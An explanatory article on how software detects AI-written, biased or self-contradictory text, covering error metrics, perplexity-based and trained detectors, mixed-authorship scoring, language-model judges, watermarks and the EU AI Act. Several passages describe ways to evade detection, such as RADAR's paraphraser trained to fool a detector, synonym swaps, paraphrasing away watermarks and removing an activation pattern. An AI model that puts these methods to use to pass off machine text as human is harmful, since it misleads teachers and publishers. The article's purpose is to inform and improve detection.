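# Using AI to check AI: how reliably software detects AI-written text, bias and inconsistency

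## What the tools check and how their errors are counted

AI text checkers are programs used to check whether a machine wrote a text, whether the text is biased, or whether it contradicts itself. Schools use them on essays, publishers on manuscripts, and companies and AI developers on the output of their own models. Much of this writing came from an AI system, so one model is often used to examine another's text.

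An invented paragraph from a clinic's newsletter gives all of them something to find:

> The Harbour Street clinic opened in 2019. Older patients are naturally slow with the new booking app, so reception should not expect much of them. The clinic has not closed for a single day since it opened. During the two-week closure in August 2021, nurses visited patients at home.

An authorship detector (a program that scores how likely it is that an AI wrote a text) gives the whole paragraph one score, such as 0.72 out of 1. A bias checker examines each sentence and picks out the remark about older patients. A contradiction checker compares all six pairs of sentences and picks out the claim that the clinic never closed and the mention of a two-week closure. A positive result from any of these tools is called a flag. Checking whether a flag is correct takes different work for each tool, though all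 the flags may appear as the same yellow highlight.

### What makes a flag correct

To count a tool's mistakes, testers need a set of labels they take as correct, called the ground truth. For authorship, the ground truth is whether a person wrote the text, a model generated it, or both contributed. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, call this creation history the text's genesis. They treat it as an objective property and note that it usually goes unrecorded. Nobody can check a detector's answer by rereading the text, so testers use texts whose history they already know, typically because they had a model generate the AI-written ones.

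Even a full record of how a text was written would not settle its label, because someone still has to decide how much AI writing makes it AI-written. Suppose the clinic's manager wrote most of the newsletter paragraph and a chatbot added the sentence about home visits, which makes up 12 of the 49 words, or about a quarter. Dycke and colleagues count a document as AI-written if the AI's share of it is at least a chosen cut-off, τ. The newsletter is therefore AI-written if τ is 0.2, but human-written if τ is 0.5. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes the labelling rule as a function g, chosen by whoever builds the test, that turns a text's complicated history Z into a label Y = g(Z). The detector has only the finished words to go on. It can match the labels very well even if g has little to do with what a teacher wants to know, such as whether a student went beyond the grammar corrections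 that the course allows.

(Partial records are becoming more common. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of text-generating systems to mark their output in machine-readable form. The grace period for systems already on the EU market before August 2026 ended on December 2, the deadline that Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, explains. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has set out how it will mark Claude's text, as Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reported. But a mark is not a full history, and Schnell cautions that even a validly signed record of a text's production may be untrue or incomplete.)

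Checking for bias means judging visible text rather than recovering a hidden fact. Everyone can see the sentence about older patients, but people may disagree about whether anything is wrong with it. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) argues that analysing "bias" is inherently normative because it rests on judgments about which behaviour is harmful, whether or not the analysts state them. The paper advises analysts to state those judgments, including who is harmed and why the behaviour counts as harmful. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) asks anyone who measures bias to say what its absence would look like.

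The tool should flag the clinic's sentence under a rule against attributing traits to people because of their age, but probably not under a rule that covers only slurs and insults. A more permissive rule about age might allow claims about averages that are supported by evidence. It could allow "older patients take longer with the app on average" but not "naturally slow." *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025) describes two hypothetical systems, a moderation system that engineers in the Netherlands build around a definition specific to their region and a classifier that academics train to reflect diverse opinions. The paper does not argue for either approach and says only that it should be clear what each system flags as bias. In practice, the ground truth comes from people who label examples under a rule like these. A checker that "finds 90% of biased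 sentences" has therefore found 90% of the sentences those people marked, and the figure is not much use to someone who applies a different rule.

Contradiction is the easiest of the three for a reader to check, because both statements are on the page. The instructions to annotators in *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) use the plain definition, that contradicting sentences cannot be true at the same time. Mary cannot be on vacation in Florida and also at the office, working. Likewise, a clinic that closed for two weeks in 2021 has closed for at least a day since 2019, and a reader can confirm the clash without knowing anything about the clinic. (Which of the two statements is false is another matter, and the newsletter alone won't settle it.)

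Researchers call the underlying task natural language inference. It means deciding whether one statement supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open. The difficulty is working out whether both statements are about the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "a boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other only if they refer to the same boat. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) explains why no blanket assumption fixes this. If annotators never assume that two sentences describe the same event, they will find contradictions only between sweeping universal claims. If they always assume it, even unrelated sentences contradict each other, such as one about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court and one about having a sandwich for lunch.

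People seem to cope with this better than the theory suggests they should. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) reports that, surprisingly, the problem was not a major one for its annotators. Still, some pairs have no good answer. The rating instructions in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (2025) include a separate label for ambiguous reference. "The clinic" is plainly the same clinic throughout one newsletter, but it might not be across two documents. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) also points out that it makes little sense to ask whether a question is true given some other sentence.

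### How a program arrives at a verdict

Most of these tools contain a language model, which takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33 after the words "So long and thanks for". To generate text, the program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. To score existing text, it looks up the probability that the model assigned to each token in the text. Some authorship detectors use such scores.

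The same probabilities can be used to label text. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the model receives the unfinished statement "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is", and the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token are compared. The more probable token becomes the label.

There are two common ways to build a checker on top of this machinery. One is to train a classifier on labelled examples. Developers often start with an encoder, a model that represents each token as a list of numbers computed from the words on both sides of it. They then fine-tune it, adjusting its internal weights until its outputs match the labels as well as possible. The result is a program that does one job, such as sorting essays into human and AI-written. It learned whatever rule it follows from the examples and has no instructions that anyone could read.

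A language-model judge, by contrast, is a general-purpose model given written instructions to grade or label a text, often one written by another model. According to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the instructions typically include criteria or a rubric covering properties such as correctness and relevance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample prompts, including one that tells the judge to reason step by step and then rate a single answer from 1 to 10, and another that tells it to choose the better of two answers. A judge can also use a reference answer, which helps when its own factual knowledge may be unreliable. For the clinic's newsletter, the prompt might list the kinds of generalisation that count as bias and ask for every sentence containing one.

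A large part of the appeal is that a user can change the rubric in a minute without retraining anything. But the grade is itself generated text. When a judge model returns a 7, it has produced "7" as a probable continuation of the prompt, without measuring quality on a fixed scale. A judge may also make the same mistakes as the model whose text it is grading.

### Counting the mistakes

Somebody has to choose the threshold, the score above which a tool flags a text. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter marks both as spam, but with a threshold of 0.95, it marks only the first. Raising an AI detector's threshold generally means that it flags fewer human-written texts but misses more AI-written ones.

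Four figures describe the result. The table gives them for authorship; for the other checks, replace "AI-written" with "biased" or "contradictory".

| Measure | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (also recall, or true-positive rate) | texts that the tool flags | all AI-written texts |
| False-positive rate | texts that the tool flags | all human-written texts |
| Precision | flags that are correct | all flags |
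| Base rate | texts that are AI-written | all texts checked |

The table omits accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, because it misleads when the fault is rare. In an extreme example from Google, only 1% of cases are positive, so a program that always answers "negative" is 99% accurate but useless.

The detection rate and the false-positive rate both start from texts whose origin is known. A teacher holding a flagged essay is in the opposite position. She knows about the flag and wants to know the origin, so the figure she needs is precision, and precision depends on how common AI-written essays were to begin with. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate. Out of all the texts checked, a share b × d are AI-written and flagged, and a share (1 − b) × f are human-written and flagged anyway. So:

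precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

A detector's precision depends on what share of the essays it checks are AI-written. If a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate checks 10,000 essays, and 10% of them are AI-written, it flags 900 of the 1,000 AI-written essays and 90 of the 9,000 human ones. Its precision is 900 out of 990, or 91%. If only 1% of the essays are AI-written, the same detector flags 90 of the 100 AI-written essays and 99 of the 9,900 human ones. Its precision falls to 90 out of 189, or 48%, so a flag is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

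When the base rate is low, the false-positive rate matters far more than the detection rate. In the 1% case, catching all the AI-written essays would raise precision only to about 50%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% while still missing a tenth of the AI-written essays would raise it to 90%. The detector in Schnell's example catches more AI-written essays (95%) but wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones, so at a base rate of 1%, only about 16% of its flags are correct.

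Low base rates are a particular problem for contradiction checkers because they compare sentences in pairs. A document of 40 sentences contains 780 pairs. If only one pair is a real contradiction and the checker wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will produce about eight false alarms and at most one correct detection. For bias, the base rate depends on the definition as well as on the texts, since a broader definition counts more sentences as biased.

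Readers can't see any of this arithmetic in a score. Schnell points out that "98% AI-generated" might be a rescaled model output, a percentile, or an estimate of how many of the sentences seem AI-like. Most people will read it as a 98% chance that an AI wrote the essay. Even if a detector's percentages were accurate probabilities on a test set split evenly between human and AI texts, they might not be accurate in a class where few students used AI. The teacher would also have to know the base rate in her own class, which usually nobody has recorded.

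### What AUROC leaves out

Because every threshold gives a different pair of error rates, researchers like to have one number that covers all thresholds. The usual choice is AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate. Google's *Classification* describes it more intuitively as the probability that the tool scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

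The curve covers every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, but a school that wants to avoid false accusations can use only the far left end. The stretch from 0 to 1% is one hundredth of the plot's width, so it can add at most 0.01 to the area under the curve. A detector could catch no AI-written text at false-positive rates up to 1% and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

Suppose a detector scores 1,000 human essays and a batch of AI-written ones. Twenty of the human essays, written in very formulaic prose, score higher than every AI-written essay, and the other 980 score lower than every AI-written essay. The AUROC is 0.98, which looks excellent. But a school that insists on a 1% false-positive rate can flag at most ten human essays, so it has to set the threshold among the scores of the twenty formulaic essays, where the detector catches none of the AI-written ones. A second detector scores 98%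 of the AI-written essays above every human essay and the remaining 2% below every human essay. Its AUROC is also 0.98, but it catches 98% of the AI-written essays at the same 1% limit.

*A Survey on Detection of LLMs-Generated Content* (2023) warns that two detectors with the same AUROC of 0.99 can differ substantially for the person using them. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the standard measure should be the detection rate at a stated false-positive rate. Perrone and Romano (2026) follow that approach in *ARB*, with the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate as their main figure and AUROC as a secondary one.

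Chicago Booth Review's *How Institutions Can Avoid Making False Claims of AI Use* describes a similar way for an institution to choose its threshold, from Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago's business school. The institution first sets a "policy cap", the highest false-positive rate it will accept. The cap determines the threshold, and the institution then decides whether the amount of AI-written text missed at that threshold is acceptable. Using the same cap makes detectors with quite different scoring scales comparable. However, the cap doesn't limit the share of accusations that are false. If one essay in every hundred were AI-written, a school using the detector from the essay example with a 1% cap would still find that 99 out of 189 flags were wrong.

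## How a program judges whether a text was written by AI

The score that a school compares with its threshold can come from different calculations. Some detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model, while others are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing. A watermark test checks for a statistical pattern that the generator was designed to add to its text. As of late 2026, asking a leading general-purpose model in plain words works about as well as using a specialised detector. These methods fail on different texts, mostly because of how each one works.

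### Scores from word probabilities

The simplest score is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The detector runs the text through the model, looks up the probability that the model gave each token, and averages the logarithms. For L tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_L:

log-perplexity = −(1/L) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_L)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

This example uses the last five words of the clinic's newsletter, "nurses visited patients at home", with each word as one token. The probabilities are invented.

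| Token | Probability given the words before it | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| nurses | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| visited | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| patients | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| at | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| home | 0.8 | 0.223 |

The last column adds up to 6.908, so the log-perplexity is 1.38 and the perplexity is about 4, the same as if each token had been picked from four equally likely ones. If the nurses had visited patients "at sea", and the model had given "sea" a probability of 0.0008, that one odd word in five would have quadrupled the perplexity to about 16.

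Low perplexity should indicate machine writing because a language model picks each token according to its probability, so most of its words are ones to which a similar model would also assign a high probability. People, by contrast, choose words to express what they mean. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adds that a model trained on a huge body of text reflects how people write collectively rather than how any one person writes. According to the *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024), the first version of the commercial detector GPTZero combined perplexity with "burstiness", the variation in perplexity over the course of a text.

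But a lot of human writing is predictable too. After "1, 2, 3," the continuation "4, 5, 6" has a very low perplexity no matter who typed it. Perplexity is also low, though less so, for form letters, the methods paragraphs of lab reports, and essays by people who write in a second language and stick to common words.

A detector can also mistake AI text for human writing. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is unsurprising given that request, but a detector has only the answer, in which "capybara" and "astrophysicist" appear together for no apparent reason. Its perplexity was well above the average for both human and machine text, so a simple perplexity test would have classified it as human.

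#### Comparing a text with its near-copies

One way around this is to check whether a text is more probable than slightly different versions of itself. In *DetectGPT*, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) hypothesized that machine text tends to lie near a local peak of the probability function of the model that produced it, so a small rewrite usually lowers its probability. Human text need not be near a peak, so a small rewrite may lower or raise its probability under the model.

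To score a passage, DetectGPT blanks out random two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone. T5, a model trained to fill gaps, then supplies replacements. The program does this about 100 times and calculates:

score = (log-probability of the original − average log-probability of the rewrites) / standard deviation of the rewrites' log-probabilities

Suppose a passage has a log-probability of −250, and its rewrites average −262 with a standard deviation of 4. The score is the drop divided by the standard deviation, or 3, which suggests that a machine wrote the passage. A second passage has a log-probability of −310, and its rewrites average −311 with a standard deviation of 5, so it scores only 0.2. Because the score is based on the drop, a low starting log-probability doesn't by itself change the result. An essay about a capybara astrophysicist starts low, but its rewrites do too because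 they keep the same unusual subject.

DetectGPT is slow because changing a word alters the probabilities of everything after it, so the scoring model has to process every rewrite from scratch. Bao and colleagues avoided this by leaving the passage unchanged. At each position, Fast-DetectGPT keeps the preceding words fixed and uses the model's probabilities for the other tokens that could have appeared there. One pass through the model gives all of these probabilities. On the same hardware, a test that took DetectGPT about 22 hours took Fast-DetectGPT about four minutes.

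Here is the calculation at a single position. After "nurses visited patients at", suppose the model gives "home" a probability of 0.8, and "work" and "school" 0.1 each. The average log-probability of a token drawn from this list is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.1, or about −0.64. "Home" has a log-probability of −0.22, which is 0.42 better than that average. "Work" has −2.30, which is 1.66 worse. Fast-DetectGPT adds up these differences over the whole passage and divides the total by its expected spread:

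score = (log-probability of the text − expected log-probability of sampled alternatives) / standard deviation of the alternatives

Bao and colleagues found that machine text typically scored around 3 and human text close to 0.

However, a generator that picked "home" exactly 80% of the time would gain 0.42 each time it did and lose 1.66 the other 20% of the time, which averages out to zero. So a program that drew tokens in proportion to the scoring model's probabilities would score about the same as the human writers did. The method works only to the extent that generators favour likely tokens more strongly than those probabilities do. They often do, because common settings rule out the least likely tokens or otherwise raise the chance of drawing likely ones, but the people running the models can change these settings.

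All these scores also need token probabilities from some model, ideally the one that wrote the text. A teacher doesn't know which model that was, and its developer may not reveal the probabilities. Bao and colleagues therefore also used substitutes, with one small open model to generate the alternatives and another to score them. This assumes that models trained on similar human writing assign similar probabilities to tokens. *Glimpse* (2024) describes a way to estimate the missing part of a proprietary model's probabilities so that Fast-DetectGPT can use them.

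#### Binoculars

Hans and colleagues deal with the capybara problem by estimating how surprising the text ought to be. Their detector, Binoculars, uses two closely related models (in their main version, Falcon-7B and a variant of it that its developers tuned to follow instructions). One of them provides the ordinary log-perplexity of the text. The detector then compares the two models' predictions at every position and works out how surprising one model's choices would be to the other, on average. Hans and colleagues call this quantity the cross-perplexity. Where M₁(v) and M₂(v) are the probabilities that the two models give to token v at some position:

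log cross-perplexity = −(average over positions) of the sum over all tokens v of M₁(v) × ln M₂(v)

Binoculars score = log-perplexity / log cross-perplexity

At each position, the word the writer chose affects the top of the fraction but not the bottom, which depends only on the two models' predictions. A bizarre subject makes both models less certain, so both numbers rise. The ratio stays low if the writer's choices were no more surprising than another model's would have been. People's word choices should differ from the first model's predictions more than the closely related second model's do, which raises the ratio for human text.

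The capybara text had a log-perplexity of 2.20 and a Binoculars score of 0.73, which implies a log cross-perplexity of about 3.0. Binoculars classifies texts that score below 0.901 as machine-written, so it correctly flagged this one. Human texts average about 1. Random strings of tokens score around 1.35, even further above the threshold, because no decent language model would produce them.

Binoculars still misclassifies some famous human texts as machine-written. The US Constitution scored 0.76, well inside the machine range, and three of the eleven famous texts that Hans and colleagues tried fell on the machine side of the threshold. These texts appear so often in training data that language models can reproduce them and easily predict each next word. Emi and Spero cite the Declaration of Independence as another text that perplexity-based methods misclassify.

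Hans and colleagues argue that this is consistent with what the score measures, which is how likely it is that a similar language model could have generated the text. A model could certainly have generated the Constitution. That is a fair description of the method, but a school wants to know whether a model did generate the text. A student can write an essay herself that is so predictable that a model could have generated it.

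### Classifiers trained on examples

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of human and machine text, so its developers don't need a theory of how the two differ. Choosing those examples is difficult. If most of the human texts are restaurant reviews and most of the AI texts are school essays, a classifier can get nearly everything right by telling reviews from essays.

OpenAI tried to avoid this with the classifier it released in January 2023. *RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) says the company cut Wikipedia and other web articles short, had 34 models write the rest, and paired each result with the original article. On a set of difficult English texts, the classifier caught only 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human-written ones. OpenAI withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy.

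Hu and colleagues trained their own detector, RADAR, against an opponent. They began with 160,000 human-written web documents and had a language model continue each from its first 30 tokens, which gave them matching AI texts. Then they trained two models in alternation:

1. A paraphraser rewrites the AI texts. Its reward is the probability that the detector gives to "human", so training pushes it towards rewrites that the detector misses.
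2. The detector trains on the human texts, the original AI texts and the new paraphrases, with both kinds of AI text labelled as AI.

The rounds continue until performance on a separate set of texts stops improving. Whenever the paraphraser's rewrites expose a weakness, the detector trains on them to correct it. Because each human document now has two AI versions, Hu and colleagues give the AI texts less weight in training so that they don't outweigh the human ones. The finished product is the detector alone, which held up better than its rivals against a different paraphraser, though one paraphraser doesn't represent every way of rewriting a text.

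#### Pairing and retraining at Pangram

Emi and Spero work at Pangram Labs, a company that sells an AI detector, and their 2024 report explains how they trained an early version of it. They had about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier, when AI-written text was unlikely to have been included by mistake. For each human text they trained on, they had a model write a "synthetic mirror", an AI text on the same topic and of about the same length.

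For a restaurant review, the prompt might specify the restaurant, the star rating and the word count. For an essay, the model suggests a title for the original and then writes a new essay with that title. Sometimes the model also has to begin with the original's opening sentences, which brings its style closer to the original's. Emi and Spero remove giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay about", because otherwise the classifier would learn to look for those and little else. Since the topic and length match, the classifier has to rely on the remaining differences.

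More data of this kind stopped helping after only about 40,000 examples of each type of text, because most examples were too easy to teach the classifier anything more. So Emi and Spero ran the partly trained classifier on the rest of their human documents and collected the ones it wrongly flagged. They made a mirror of each, added both versions to the training set, trained again, and repeated the process until it stopped helping. This is called hard negative mining, where a "negative" is a human text.

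If the classifier mistook a formal human product review for AI writing, the review would thus return to the training set, labelled as human, next to an AI review of the same product. By the company's own measurements, the false-positive rate on human texts it had set aside for testing fell from 2.29% to 0.02%.

The method needs a large pool of human writing to search for text the detector misclassifies. The 2024 pool contained 15 million reviews but only 23,000 pieces of student writing, too few for the mining step. This shortage matters because schools use the tool, although mining other kinds of text seemed to help with kinds that the training set lacked, such as email. Pangram has since released several new versions.

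#### What a trained classifier responds to

Researchers have to work out by experiment what rule a trained classifier has learned. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the same language models before and after post-training. Before post-training, a base model has only learned to continue text from a vast collection of documents. Post-training turns it into a helpful assistant, using examples and feedback that reward polished, well-organised answers. The researchers gave both versions the same human-written openings of stories, essays, news articles and other texts, and kept only continuations of similar length.

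Pangram flagged 98.5% of the continuations from the post-trained models but only 9.2% of those from the base models. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively. Models wrote all of these continuations, so the detectors were largely picking up the style that post-training adds.

To test this, Anand and colleagues averaged each post-trained model's internal activity while it wrote, subtracted the average for its base version, and removed the resulting pattern as the post-trained model generated new text. The share of texts that Pangram flagged fell by 73 to 98 percentage points for 8 of 11 models, but by less than six points for two others. The researchers had used Pangram to choose which version of the pattern to remove, but two other detectors also flagged less text from every model.

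A classifier like Pangram is therefore more accurately called a detector of AI-assistant style. In most schools the difference hardly matters, because students who use AI nearly always use an assistant. But because the classifier relies on style, it can mistake a person's work for AI text if they write in that style.

This also explains why perplexity scores and trained classifiers can disagree. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, found that swapping in synonyms harms probability scores much more than it harms trained classifiers. A rare synonym is less predictable than the word it replaces but leaves most of the style intact.

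### Texts that are partly AI-written

Classifiers like these learn from two labels, human and AI, but a lot of real writing mixes the two. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025), a project from Pangram and two universities, distinguishes between two kinds of mixing. If the clinic's manager wrote most of the newsletter and a chatbot added the last sentence, the mixing is heterogeneous. Each word has one author, and a detector could in principle find where the chatbot's writing begins. If the manager wrote the whole paragraph and a chatbot rephrased it, the mixing is homogeneous. Every sentence combines her ideas with the chatbot's wording, so there is no boundary to find, and it makes little sense to attribute each word to one or the other.

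When an AI has rephrased a human's text, EditLens estimates how much the AI changed. Thai and colleagues took human texts from before 2022 and had AI edit them using 303 instructions, from "Fix any mistakes" to "Make it more descriptive". They had each text before and after editing, so they could measure the change in two ways.

One measure turns the original and edited texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and calculates the distance between the lists. The other, called soft n-grams, takes every short phrase in the edited text and checks whether the original contains a phrase with a similar meaning. If 70 out of 100 phrases have a match, the similarity is 0.7 and the amount of editing is 0.3. Deleting sentences doesn't count as a change on this measure, because everything that remains still has a match. Three people experienced with AI writing compared pairs of edited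 texts and judged which text in each pair had more AI editing. Both measures matched their judgments reasonably well, though far from perfectly.

Thai and colleagues then fine-tuned a language model to predict the amount of editing from the edited text alone, since a teacher has only the essay that the student handed in. The best possible prediction is the average amount of AI editing among training texts that look like the one being scored. EditLens can't recover the student's first draft, and two essays that read the same get the same score even if only one went through a chatbot.

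A program needs cut-offs to turn a score of this kind into a verdict. For one version of EditLens, *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) counts scores below 0.16 as human, scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as edited and anything higher as AI-generated. The practical advantage of a sliding scale over a yes-or-no answer is that users can adjust the cut-offs. For example, a school that allows proofreading could raise the lower one.

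#### Segments and "mixed" verdicts

Pangram brought this approach into its commercial detector with version 3.0 in December 2025. It sorts texts into four categories: wholly human, slightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted and wholly AI-generated. The detector also analyses segments of longer documents separately to catch texts that a person began and an AI finished, according to The Decoder's *Pangram 3.0 AI text detector claims up to 99.98% accuracy*. Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026) say in *Pangram 4 Technical Report* that the next major version is better at finding the boundaries between human and AI writing and at recognising AI passages scattered among human ones.

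*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) describes the raw output of Pangram version 3.3. For each stretch of text, called a window, Pangram returns a label, an AI-assistance score, a confidence value and the window's position in the document. The study rated each book by the percentage of its windows with any label other than "Human Written", so a book with 4 such windows out of 40 would score 10%. It put books with no such windows in one band, those with up to 25% in a second, and the rest in a third.

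A window that the AI only touched up counts as much as one that it wrote from scratch, so the 10% might consist of four pages that a person wrote and the AI lightly polished.

*MixDetect* (2026) predicts a score for each word and separates the scope of the AI editing (how much of the text it affected) from its intensity (how heavily it changed those parts). Multiplying the two gives the overall amount. If an AI heavily rewrites a fifth of one essay, with an intensity of 0.9, and lightly edits 90% of another, with an intensity of 0.2, both essays score 0.18. Many teachers would treat these essays quite differently, but a single label such as "18% AI" or "mixed" doesn't distinguish them.

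Tools also use different thresholds for AI assistance. One collection of test texts labels prose as AI-written even in documents where AI changed a median of only 2% of the words. Pangram 4.1 labels a text AI-assisted only when the amount of editing, which the company measures with soft n-grams, exceeds a threshold. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) therefore excludes these lightly edited texts when grading Pangram, because its answers would have counted as mistakes under a definition it doesn't use.

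*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that, according to its documentation, Pangram 4.1 is not intended for AI translations or reference lists, and that extracting text from a PDF can introduce errors. A student who wrote an essay in Spanish and had AI translate it should therefore not expect a meaningful score.

### Asking a general-purpose model

One way to judge whether an AI wrote a text is to ask a chatbot. Researchers used to dismiss this method, and were right to for older models. Desai and colleagues gave 72 models, released between July 2024 and November 2026, the same written instructions and one document at a time, with no web access or examples. The best recent models matched trained detectors such as Pangram. One of the researchers works at Pangram, so bias in the company's favor is unlikely to explain this result. Running GPT-6.1 Sol this way cost $27 per 1,000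 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram 4.1 at its standard price.

The prompt asks the model to judge separately who came up with the ideas and who wrote the prose. A person might retell a chatbot's plot in her own words, or have a chatbot write up her own argument. For each judgment, the model lists its observations with quotations, rates how strongly each one suggests a human or an AI, weighs them, and estimates the AI's share on a scale from 0 to 1. Desai and colleagues count a share of 0.5 or more as AI. Listing the observations before giving a verdict improved the model's accuracy, in one case by more than 10 percentage points.

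This gives teachers reasons and quotations, where other detectors give only a score, but the listed reasons may not be what produced the verdict. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged texts written entirely by humans, 9.5% of its explanations cited a date as evidence that the text predated modern language models. Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents that contained dates, and Opus 5.5 changed at most four of its 190 verdicts on either question, no more than when the researchers reran the same prompt. So the dates made almost no difference to the verdicts, even though some explanations cited them. Such explanations can direct a teacher to passages worth discussing with the student, but they aren't a reliable record of how the model decided.

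### Watermarks

The methods described so far infer an AI's involvement from ordinary features of the text. A watermark is a pattern that the generator adds so that a later test can find it. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland introduced the best-known scheme for text in 2023. It puts the pattern in the choice of tokens.

Before picking each token, the generator uses a secret key and the preceding token or tokens to split its vocabulary into two random-looking lists. A fraction γ of all tokens goes on a green list and the rest on a red list. The generator then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the scores of the green tokens before converting all the scores to probabilities. The lists are different for the next token.

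If the green tokens together have a probability of 0.5, setting δ = 2 multiplies their odds by e², or about 7.4, and raises their probability to about 0.88. If one red token has a probability of 0.99 because it is the only sensible continuation, the same boost raises the green tokens' combined probability from 0.01 to only about 0.07, so the generator still picks the red token about 93% of the time. This protects the quality of the text, but it leaves only a weak watermark in factual answers and computer code, which often allow little choice of tokens.

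Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. They don't need the language model. In a text of T tokens without the watermark, about γT should be green, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). If g tokens are green, the test is:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, chance alone would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. If the count is 130, z = 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. About one in 90,000 unwatermarked texts would score that high. The same 65% share of green tokens is much weaker evidence in a shorter text. At half the length, z is 3, which about one in 740 unwatermarked texts would reach.

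Unlike with the other methods, developers can calculate a watermark test's false-positive rate from its design, without first collecting human essays that may not resemble the ones it will later judge. The calculation assumes that each token's colour is independent of the others. Repeating a phrase also repeats its colours, so a careful test counts a repeated phrase only once. A person who quotes a long watermarked passage will also trigger the test.

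#### SynthID-Text

The green list distorts the generator's probabilities, which somewhat lowers the quality of the text. Other schemes avoid this by deriving the random numbers that a generator already uses to draw its tokens from a secret key. The generator's choices still look random to anyone without the key, but someone who has it can check whether the text fits the numbers.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, described in *Nature* in October 2024, watermarks text by choosing each token through a tournament. The generator draws several candidate tokens from its normal probabilities. In each round, a secret key and the preceding words determine a random-looking score of 0 or 1 for each candidate. The candidates are compared in pairs, and the one with the higher score advances, with ties settled at random. The last remaining candidate is added to the text.

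In a one-round tournament between two different tokens, the winner scores 1 unless both candidates score 0, so its chance of scoring 1 is three in four, compared with one in two for a token in ordinary text. A detector with the key can therefore average the scores over many tokens and check whether the result is well above 0.5. If both candidates are the same token, because the model gave that token a very high probability, the chance of a 1 stays at one in two, so SynthID-Text has the same weakness as the green list when the wording is predictable. Neither candidate has an advantage before the key assigns the scores, so over many keys each token still appears as often as the model's probabilities specify.

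Google tested the system on about 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot and found no statistically significant drop in users' ratings. It also published the code.

#### What the generator has to do

A watermark works only if the company running the generator switches it on, keeps the key secret and gives other people some way to run the test. Text from a generator without a watermark has no pattern to find, so a negative result doesn't show that a person wrote the text. A positive result points only to the provider whose key was used. A test with Gemini's key, for example, can't show whether ChatGPT wrote a text.

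Emi and Spero argued in 2024 that watermarking was impractical because capable models without watermarks were already in circulation and nobody could enforce the use of watermarks. Their company sells an alternative to watermarking, but their point about circulation is hard to dispute. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it with ordinary sampling, which adds no watermark. Paraphrasing can also weaken a watermark, because the replacement words may not be ones the watermark favours. Watermark tests therefore suit a provider that wants to recognise its own output much better than they suit a teacher who doesn't know which tool a student used.

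### What the law requires

The law has begun to require some of the missing cooperation. The EU's AI Act now obliges providers of both older and newer systems to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video and to make them detectable as artificially generated. The providers' technique must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as is technically feasible.

The Act does not require watermarks in the wording, and its introductory notes also list metadata, cryptographic proofs of origin, logging and fingerprints. This leaves a large gap for plain text, because a file's metadata disappears when a student copies the words into a new document. A provider can also check whether a text came from its system by searching a log of everything the system has produced, but only if it is willing to keep the log and let others search it.

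The Act exempts systems that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input. A tool that corrects the spelling in the clinic's newsletter doesn't have to mark the result, but one that writes the sentence about home visits does. Much of the writing that EditLens measures falls between these cases, and the Act doesn't set a percentage at which editing becomes substantial.

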